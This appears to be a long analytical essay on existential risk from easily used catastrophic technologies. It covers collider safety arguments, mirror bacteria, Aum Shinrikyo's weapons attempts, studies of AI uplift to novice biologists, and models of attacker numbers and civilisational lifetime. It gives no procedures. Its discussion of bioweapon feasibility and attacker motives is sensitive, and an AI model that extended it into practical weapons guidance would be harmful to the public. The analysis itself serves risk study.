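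According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), the physicist Frank Donahoe wrote in *Nature* in October 1969 that polywater was "the most dangerous material on earth" and that people should treat it like a deadly virus until it was shown to be safe. He feared that it would feed on natural water and turn the Earth into a "reasonable facsimile of Venus", as Time reported in *Unnatural Water*. Lippincott told Time that the danger was slight, but scientists should handle polywater with care until they knew more.

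If Donahoe had been right, polywater would have met most of the conditions for a recipe for ruin. Laboratories made it in two or three days with a vacuum, some water vapour and fine glass tubes. Sceptics argued that if polywater converted ordinary water, all the water it touched should have changed already, so the claim about its stability was probably wrong.

After a game of handball, Denis Rousseau, a young researcher at Bell Labs, wrung the sweat out of his T-shirt, put a sample in his spectrometer, and found that its spectrum matched that of polywater. His result, published in January 1971, settled the matter. Polywater was ordinary water with impurities in it. Deryagin conceded two years later, and Physics Today's *Anomalous water* reported that his group had found silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples.

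Scientists exposed the error fairly quickly, but they continued to work on the substance in the meantime, even after the physicist Donahoe published his warning. Believers kept trying to make samples large enough to analyse, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon was paying for research to get ahead of the Soviet Union. Most of the researchers thought the warning was silly, and they were right, but they did not yet have the evidence to prove it.

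### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth, and the laboratory asked four physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possibilities:

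- A collision might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet.
- It might tip empty space into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- It might make a strangelet, a small lump of hypothetical "strange matter" that turned any nucleus it absorbed into more of the same.

They dismissed black holes on theoretical grounds, because gravity in the collisions would be at most about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force. For the other two dangers, they also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have collided with one another and with moons and planets for billions of years. If such collisions were likely to cause a disaster, they would already have done so.

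The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 to show that colliders would not destabilise empty space. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ over its lifetime. Dividing the second number by the first gives a risk of at most about 2 in 10³⁶.

Strangelets were harder to rule out. One could be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it survived for long enough, a collider could make such a lump, and the lump had a negative charge, because a positive one would repel ordinary nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues judged each of these four conditions unlikely. They added that iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon.

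This evidence has gaps, because a strangelet made on the Moon by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, whereas two beams meeting head-on in a collider could leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would eventually end up in new stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. They estimated the risk at below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran, and concluded that the machine was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

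But that estimate fails if strangelets fall apart on their long journey to a star, since one made in a laboratory might still last long enough to do harm. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined loopholes in both sets of evidence, but stressed that these did not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that a loophole in the evidence from cosmic rays doesn't make a disaster any more likely, and that basic physics would rule one out even without that evidence.

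#### Evidence that only survivors can see

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can observe only a planet that has survived. Even if nearly all planets like ours were destroyed early on, everyone alive would be living on one of the exceptions and would see a long and peaceful history.

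Distant stars are better evidence against strangelets, because people would survive to see one explode. They provide no evidence against vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light, because the sky would look normal until it arrived.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters that sterilise whole regions of space were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the disasters reached them. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most once in a billion years, with 99.9 per cent confidence, and that the risk from colliders is below one in a trillion per year.

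*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes the reasoning. If planets are destroyed one by one at a constant rate, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of lasting the next few billion years, so the date when the Earth formed is no evidence about the rate. The objection is sound for dangers that strike planets separately, but weaker for a change in empty space, which could wipe out a region before later planets had formed in it.

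RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed this flaw in its safety case. The machine was almost certainly safe anyway, but the expert reviewers had missed the flaw, which was in the reasoning rather than the physics.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues worked out how much a possible mistake should matter. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then the full risk is

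P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument holds, multiplied by the chance that it holds, and the second is the risk if it fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, and the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

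A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculations contain a mistake. As an example of wrong theory, they give Lord Kelvin, who put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. Longer arguments have more room for error. The strangelet estimate by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake, far larger than the risk they calculated.

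The other number is much harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000:

| Risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Full risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the bottom row, the possibility of a mistake makes no difference. This is where Jaffe and colleagues disagree with Ord and colleagues. Jaffe and colleagues think that if one safety argument failed, the risk would still be tiny, because nothing in physics suggests a disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has a good basis for such a low number. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety case had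 only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think anyone claiming so low a figure should have to argue for it.

The physicists have the stronger argument when a danger requires several unlikely things to be true together, as with strangelets. Even if the evidence from the Moon were flawed, all four conditions would be as unlikely as before. But when a calculation is the only reason to believe in safety, Ord and his co-authors have the stronger argument. The situation in 1942 was closer to this, because there was a plausible way for the air to catch fire and only a calculation to show that it wouldn't.

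Several independent arguments make a safety case stronger, because all of them would have to fail for it to be wrong. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made such a case about black holes that the LHC might make. They argued that any black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without harming it. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

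Several arguments together can justify a much lower estimate of the chance of disaster, but not an arbitrarily low one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far greater than that. Theory can also change, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind an early assurance that accelerators of the time could not make black holes.

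Critics objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible way for an act to cause disaster, not doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their argument is wrong and the one-in-a-billion estimate should stand, the 10 per cent chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

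The formula also applies to the wider dispute. Anyone who concludes that recipes for ruin are extremely unlikely ever to appear has to allow for a mistake in the argument, and no argument for the friendly view is as rigorous as the one from cosmic rays. The possibility of a mistake also lowers estimates close to certainty, so it applies equally to anyone who is sure that ruin is coming.

### From accidents to recipes

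Nearly all of these cases are what Bostrom calls Type-0 vulnerabilities, in which people cause a disaster unintentionally. Igniting the atmosphere would have required a nuclear bomb, and producing strangelets would have required a collider that only a large laboratory could build. Either danger, if real, might have ended the world, but no individual could have brought it about cheaply. The physicists' reassuring results are therefore good evidence about accidents at the frontier of physics, but only weak evidence about whether recipes for ruin exist.

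The barrier to building nuclear weapons has been scarce fissile material, which Nielsen says the countries that have the bomb still control fairly well.

The argument from cosmic rays doesn't apply to recipes either because, as Nielsen argued about ice-nine, something that only a designer would put together hasn't been through anything like 10⁴⁷ natural trials.

### Mirror life

There is less doubt in biology than in physics that the harm is possible. Living things copy themselves, and past plagues have shown how much damage that can do. It is still uncertain whether a few people could deliberately cause something worse, and how hard that would be.

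The most serious candidate for a new danger of this kind is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms use the same form of each main type. For instance, they all build their proteins from "left-handed" parts. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one or found one in nature.

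In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that such bacteria might get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create them unless new evidence showed they would be safe. Nielsen describes the fear that the bacteria could spread unchecked and drive many species extinct. Several of the scientists gave up their work on mirror life, which they had pursued out of curiosity.

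The argument from nature gives little reassurance about mirror bacteria. Evolution changes organisms in small steps, and no existing organism is a small step from one with all its molecules reversed. Mirror bacteria have never overrun the Earth, probably only because none have ever existed.

Much about the danger is still uncertain, including how well a mirror organism could feed itself outside a laboratory, where much of the food would have the wrong handedness. Some researchers also think the warning could do harm. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, the biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image proteins, argued that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that fear of them should not stop research on mirror-image molecules. The warning did not oppose that research either, since some of these molecules may make longer-lasting medicines. The two sides disagree more about how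 close researchers are to being able to build a mirror bacterium, and at what point on the way they should stop, than about whether anyone should build one.

Mirror life isn't currently a recipe for ruin, because a small group with ordinary skills couldn't create it. The 2024 warning estimated that the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and making it would take a major effort by experts. That could change as biological tools improve. The difficulty of making the first one is also a poor measure of the later danger, because the bacterium would reproduce and nobody would have to repeat the original work.

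The response to the warning is encouraging because scientists recognised a dangerous line of research years before anyone could complete it and left it alone. People would need to do the same with any ball in Bostrom's urn that seemed dangerous. But restraint was easy in this case, since few laboratories were involved, the goal was remote, and a complete mirror organism promised little profit or military advantage. It would be much harder for research that was about to produce a valuable drug.

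### Hands-on skill, and how much AI adds to it

Practical skill is one of the main barriers to dangers closer to present abilities. Written instructions leave out much of what biologists learn at the bench, and beginners often fail without knowing why. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and had limited success, even with scientifically trained members.

AI could weaken this barrier by giving beginners an expert to consult at every step. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, using either mid-2025 AI models or the internet without them. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole set, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference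 that was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent biologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because the percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced a beginner's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

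AI models have also improved a great deal since then. Anthropic, a leading developer, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for help with existing kinds of weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

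These assessments are more recent than the trial, but they do not show that beginners now succeed in the laboratory. A developer may treat a threshold as reached, as a sensible precaution, because it can no longer rule out the danger. Lack of knowledge probably protects people less than it did in 2025. Lack of practical skill probably still offers some protection, but nobody has measured this well for current models.

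Biologists also disagree about whether AI will soon let people design living things nearly from scratch. Nielsen, who is not a biologist, found that some of the experts he spoke to were sceptical, while others fully expected it.

### How far a short list can take us

The record so far is a few false alarms and one serious candidate that nobody can yet build. This somewhat favours the friendly view, since each alarm could have been real. But scientists could investigate these dangers only because somebody had already thought of how they might happen. A danger like the one Admiral Leahy couldn't believe in would not have been among them until shortly before it was discovered.

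The wider history of invention is a larger sample, though still a small one. Suppose people have made 100,000 important inventions and none was a recipe for ruin. A standard statistical rule then gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 inventions are recipes for ruin. If the true rate were at that limit, the next 100,000 inventions would still have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

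The calculation treats inventions as random draws from an urn that never changes. Deutsch would object that earlier discoveries make later ones safer, and Nielsen that deeper understanding leads to more powerful and more dangerous ones. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also biased evidence about recipes that would have killed everybody, as Tegmark and Bostrom described, because nobody would have survived to observe one.

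## How many people would use a recipe for ruin

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would follow a recipe for ruin, and that no punishment would deter them. He calls these people the apocalyptic residual. At today's population, there would be more than 8,200 of them. He has no survey to support this estimate, but argues that human character varies so much that for any act, however reckless or cruel, some small fraction of people would choose it, out of hatred, nihilism, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He expects the fraction to grow after a first attack, because everyone would then know that one was possible.

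The number of people it would take to destroy civilisation depends on the recipe. Bostrom imagines two scenarios in which a team of five could make a weapon with a year's work. In "moderately easy nukes" the weapon is one small bomb, and in "moderately easy bio-doom" it is a pathogen that kills billions. He thinks a civilisation facing the pathogen would probably last only a few years. Willing teams are equally rare in both scenarios, but civilisation could survive dozens of the bombs, while a single release of the pathogen would end it.

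### The arithmetic of rare intentions

Suppose *n* people can follow a recipe, and each has a chance *p* per year of trying and succeeding. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

| People able | *p* is one in a million | *p* is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
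| 1 million | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100 million | Almost certain | 63 per cent |

Only the product *np* matters, so making a recipe accessible to a hundred times as many people cancels out a hundredfold drop in each person's chance of using it. For a weapon that destroys one city, the average number of attacks is a more useful measure than the chance of at least one. If a million people could attack and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about one attack a year. That would be horrifying, but far short of the hundreds of lost cities that would devastate civilisation.

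But people imitate one another and join groups, so they don't act independently. If attacks average one a year but come in clusters of ten, a cluster arrives about once a decade, and the chance of at least one attack in a given year falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Clustering therefore gives some protection against a recipe that needs only one user, but it raises the risk of many bombs going off within a short time.

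### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom's guess that halving the residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the Type-1 risk follows from how little anyone knows about future weapons. Let *R* be the number of people who would use the weapon and *K* the number of users needed to devastate civilisation. Devastation follows if *R* is at least *K*. Suppose *K* could lie anywhere across *D* orders of magnitude (factors of ten), each equally likely. The chance of devastation is then

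(log₁₀ *R* − log₁₀ *K*ₘᵢₙ) / *D*,

where *K*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest possible value of *K*, and *R* lies within the range. Halving *R* lowers its logarithm by 0.30, so the chance falls by 0.30/*D*. That is 10 percentage points if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and 5 points if it covers six. Bostrom's own illustration is a weapon with which one person could kill anything from a million people to everyone alive. That range covers nearly four orders, so halving the residual would lower the chance by about 8 points.

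A fall of 5 percentage points in the chance of devastation removes about 5 per cent of the risk only if devastation was nearly certain to begin with, as it is in Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability. If the chance was 20 per cent, the same fall would remove a quarter of the risk.

The derivation also assumes that everyone in the residual can act and eventually does. As long as few people can act, changing their motives does much more good. With 10,000 people able to act, halving *p* from one in a million cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 1 per cent to half a per cent. Bostrom allows for this, noting that a dangerous technique might at first be usable only by specialists in a certain type of laboratory, and that screening them could hold off the danger for several years.

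### Who would want to

Most terrorists have goals that require the world to continue. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. A North Korean government that wanted to rule more territory would gain little from a nuclear winter that ruined its farms.

In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres imagines a world where everyone has a doomsday button and asks who would deliberately press it. Someone who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everybody else's. That rules out most states and political movements. It leaves some people who think only our extinction can save the biosphere, and perhaps some who believe morality's only aim is to minimise suffering, since a world without people contains no human suffering. It also leaves people with a private grievance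 and a wish to die, such as some school shooters. Torres thinks this last type probably has the most potential members.

This test is too strict for Bostrom's hypothesis, because someone can want to kill a fifth of humanity without wanting to kill everyone. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Achieving any of these could cross Bostrom's threshold. People who aren't suicidal might also cause extinction if they wrongly expected to survive.

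Some people might press the button by mistake. In Torres's example, 500 people have access to it and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it accidentally, so the chance that somebody does within a decade is over 99 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an assumption, but the example shows why good character isn't enough to prevent ruin. Defensive researchers who handled a ruinous pathogen would add to *n* even if none of them wished anyone harm.

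### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an apocalyptic aim, money and scientific training. In 2012, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues published *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study of the cult's weapons programmes based on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that study.

The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. At first Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

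Some of Aum's plans were close to science fiction. Members searched the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its biological programme was more serious, with a leader who had done doctoral research in virology and a cult willing to spend heavily. Aum tried to make and release botulinum toxin and anthrax several times between 1990 and 1993, but is not known to have harmed anyone. One member reportedly fell into a fermenting tank, nearly drowned, and never became ill. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism, though he believes other mistakes would probably have made the attacks fail anyway. Nielsen's description of Aum's chemical and biological efforts as "especially successful" is true only of the chemical ones. In 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on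 the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

The failures led Asahara to conclude that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Aum is excellent evidence for a sceptic, because a group with thousands of members, several years and millions of dollars could not do what alarming accounts of bioterrorism suggest a few amateurs might. But the cult kept trying after each failure, and it went unpunished for a long time. After one release, neighbours complained of the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Bleek warns that a more careful group might avoid many of Aum's mistakes, and that a single case this peculiar can't support firm generalisations.

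Aum also shows how a residual can form. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes. They began by secretly disposing of the body of a follower who had died by accident, then murdered a member who wanted to leave, and each crime made it harder for them to back out. They did not each decide separately to end the world, so a formula that gives every person an independent *p* leaves out how such a group forms, as does a count of people who would already choose to do it today. A team of five, as in Bostrom's example, might need only one leader who can draw in the others.

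### Why intent and ability seldom meet

Sceptics reply that few people both want to cause mass destruction and are able to. Pinker's argument about failed plots is a general version of this reply. The bioengineer Drew Endy argues more specifically, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, that laboratory work takes practical skill, and that having the recipe doesn't mean you can "bake a soufflé".

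*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a series of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far more weak actors. The model implies that a powerful actor would probably be responsible for any attack that did happen. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

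Suppose, for illustration, that ten powerful actors and 100,000 weak ones all try to follow a recipe. Each powerful actor has a 90 per cent chance of completing any given step, and each weak actor has a 10 per cent chance. If the recipe has six steps, about five powerful actors and 0.1 weak ones succeed on average. With four steps, the averages are about seven and ten, and with two steps they are about eight and 1,000. Each step that a tool removes multiplies the expected number of successful weak actors by ten but only slightly raises the number of successful powerful ones.

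When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits everybody. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world is vastly harder than the other steps. Its spread depends mostly on its hosts and surroundings, so no amount of knowledge about the organism itself would be enough to predict it. Montague concludes that only a well-resourced group that intended harm could produce a catastrophic new agent, and that governments should look for such large programmes instead of restricting access for everyone.

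This is a strong objection to the idea that an amateur could invent a recipe for ruin, but a weaker objection to the idea that an amateur could follow one, because the hardest step may already have been done. Natural pathogens have already been tested in nature, and a state could test others. Montague accepts that a known disease such as smallpox could return, but expects existing vaccines and experience to contain it.

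Past attacks also suggest that the risk is low, but those attackers had no recipe for ruin. One estimate in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that an attack with ten times as many deaths is about a third as likely. If there is one attack a year, and an attack that kills more than five billion people has a one in ten chance of leading to extinction, the yearly extinction risk is about one in 700,000. The calculation, which its authors call naive, extends a pattern from thousands of deaths to billions, and a cheap, reliable recipe for ruin would break that pattern.

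### If tools supply the ability

If a tool gave everyone the ability to carry out a recipe for ruin, sceptics would have to argue that few people intend to. Nielsen thinks the intent to end the world is more common than people assume, but that those who have it are rarely competent. He worries about superintelligent AI partly because it could increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the effect of a milder version of this change. He estimated that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus, and that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic was 0.15 per cent. He then supposed that AI helped with planning and raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus by ten percentage points. Under these assumptions, about 981,000 people could engineer a virus and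 the yearly chance rose to 1 per cent, with a plausible range from 0.15 to 13 per cent. A panel of experts and forecasters gave slightly lower figures.

Ability grew elevenfold in this estimate but risk only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly able people are less likely to try. He puts the yearly chance of trying at about 0.3 in a million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 0.06 in a million for the graduates. The sceptic is therefore partly right. But Righetti also assumes that AI would double the graduates' chance of trying, from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million, so intent depends partly on ability, perhaps because people don't seriously consider what they believe they can't do.

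The effort required also reduces the number of people who would use a recipe for ruin. Righetti estimates that, of those who would spend a month on such a plan, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. Most would-be attackers willing to do the month's work in Nielsen's question to the oracle would therefore abandon a recipe that took a year.

Righetti expects an epidemic of this kind to kill about 2.5 million people, roughly a five-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold, so his scenario is a grave danger but not a recipe for ruin. If a true recipe were as easy and attracted as many users, a 1 per cent chance of use each year would make its use more likely than not within about 70 years. It might attract fewer users, for the reasons Torres gives. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models was inconclusive, so it is also unclear whether AI has provided the help Righetti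 imagined.

### How long a civilisation would last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks what would happen if many people permanently had the ability to end civilisation. His model has two inputs: *E*, the number of people or groups with that ability, and *P*, the chance that each one uses it in a given year. Civilisation ends the first time anyone does, so the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

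To estimate *E*, Sotos counted the authors of scientific articles on genetic techniques in the medical database PubMed from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. His formula gives these median survival times if all of them were able:

| Yearly chance per person | 180,000 able people | 1.56 million able people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 4.5 years |
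| 1 in 100 million | 390 years | 45 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3,900 years | 450 years |

Sotos suggests this could explain why we see no alien civilisations. After 80 median lifetimes, only about one in 10²⁴ would remain.

The formula is sound, but both inputs are doubtful. Writing papers on genetics doesn't make anyone able to end civilisation, and Sotos counts these authors only on the assumption that someone will discover a technique they could all use. He has no measurement of *P*, and the record can't supply one. As far as anyone knows, none of the 180,000 regular authors tried to end civilisation in those eight years, but that is only 1.44 million person-years. Even if they had all had a recipe, the lack of attempts would show with 95 per cent confidence only that *P* was below about two in a million. Showing that it was below one in a billion would take three billion person-years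 without an attempt.

Sotos also calls his survival times a best case for any given average *P*, because they would be shorter if *P* varied. That is correct if some people are more dangerous than others, but wrong if the uncertainty is about how dangerous people are in general. With a million able people and *P* known to be one in a million, the chance of surviving a decade is about one in 22,000. If *P* is instead equally likely to be one in 100 million or two in a million, the average is almost the same, but the chance of surviving the decade is about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where *P* is the lower value. Since nobody knows *P*, the short survival times in the table are not forecasts.

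In an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, civilisation would be in ruins almost at once by Bostrom's measure, though extinction would take far longer. As Sotos describes it, each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and extinction takes 8,000 years on average. At those odds, there would be about 1,000 releases in the first year. The population would collapse until attacks became rare enough for births to keep up, at perhaps a few hundred thousand people.

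Neither model includes defences that improve over time or governments that monitor people and stop attacks. Sotos treats a good defence, once deployed, as a reduction in *E*.

### States that don't want ruin

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Even with so few people, a median survival time of 1,000 years would require each leader to have less than a 0.035 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year, the median would be 35 years.

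If one actor in a million had an apocalyptic motive, the risk from that motive would be negligible among states, because there are so few of them. States are dangerous because ordinary motives can be enough to make them use a recipe for ruin. A government that fears a rival's first strike may build a weapon to deter it, and may use that weapon in a crisis because waiting seems more dangerous. This is Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability. Torres (2023) discusses a related idea from the researcher Luke Kemp, who asks who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe and focuses on powerful "Agents of Doom". Torres thinks research on existential risk needs to cover both these actors and people who want destruction for its own sake.

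A state's weapons programme could also help people who do want ruin. A government might spend years and billions testing a pathogen that it never meant to release. Anyone who later stole the results could skip the testing, which Montague thinks no small group could manage.

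## Whether defence keeps pace with discovery

Someone with a recipe for ruin who wants to use it can still fail if other people have prepared a defence. Deutsch and Tabarrok expect continued discovery to provide the necessary defences, while Bostrom thinks nobody can rely on that. Much of this disagreement is about speed, because a defence that arrives after the first attack may be too late.

### More effort can help either side

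Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how the advantage of attack or defence changes when both sides spend more. People often discuss this advantage as if it were fixed for each kind of weapon. A wall along half of a border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles the protection it gives. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

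The same thing can happen with software. A "zero-day" is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker looks hard enough to find *A* of them, and the defender looks hard enough to find *D*. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

because each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one that the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

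| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 per cent |
| 5 | 2.5 | Over 99 per cent |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90 per cent |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, since two people who each search a little will probably find different flaws. Once each side has found half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender, who misses fewer and fewer of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that better tools for finding flaws could favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, provided that defenders find flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Defenders also benefit if both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws.

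For recipes for ruin, the last column matters more than the average. A defender who has found nine of ten flaws still faces a 90 per cent chance that the attacker has the tenth. If a single success is enough to cause ruin, finding nearly all the flaws may do little to prevent it.

The result also depends on whether the openings are few enough for a defender to cover them all. There are far too many viruses that someone might engineer to prepare a vaccine for each. But a virus has only a few ways into a person's body, so blocking those routes could in principle give complete protection.

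### Growth, wealth and the hazard rate

Economists have modelled a similar race for civilisation as a whole. They use a hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If *X* is the total area under a graph of the hazard rate over time, the chance that a catastrophe never happens is e^(−*X*).

If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, the area under its curve, *X*, is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. Long-term survival is possible only if the rate falls quickly enough. For example, if the rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, *X* is about 0.14 and the chance of long-term survival is about 87 per cent.

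*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with the case where the hazard depends only on which technologies people have. In that case, speeding up all technology takes civilisation along the same path in less time. In the example above, doubling the speed would make the hazard halve every 50 years and raise the chance of survival to 93 per cent. Stopping technological progress would eventually be fatal, because today's hazard would last forever. Even returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, since people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again.

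This shows only that speed helps if the hazard is going to fall. Aschenbrenner suggested why it might in the first version of the paper, in 2020. He argued that we may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. An extra dollar of consumption means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and a rich person has a more comfortable life to lose. As incomes rise, people should therefore be willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard would rise at first, as dangerous technologies arrived, and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

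In the 2024 model, *A* is the most that people could consume with current technology, and *x* is the share of it that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is a constant multiplied by *A*^α*x*^β, so it rises with technology and falls as people give up more. Survival is possible on two conditions:

- β must be greater than α. Otherwise, a society could put all its extra output into safety and still not reduce the hazard.
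- The value of extra consumption must fall fast enough as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ, which has to be greater than 1. At exactly 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing.

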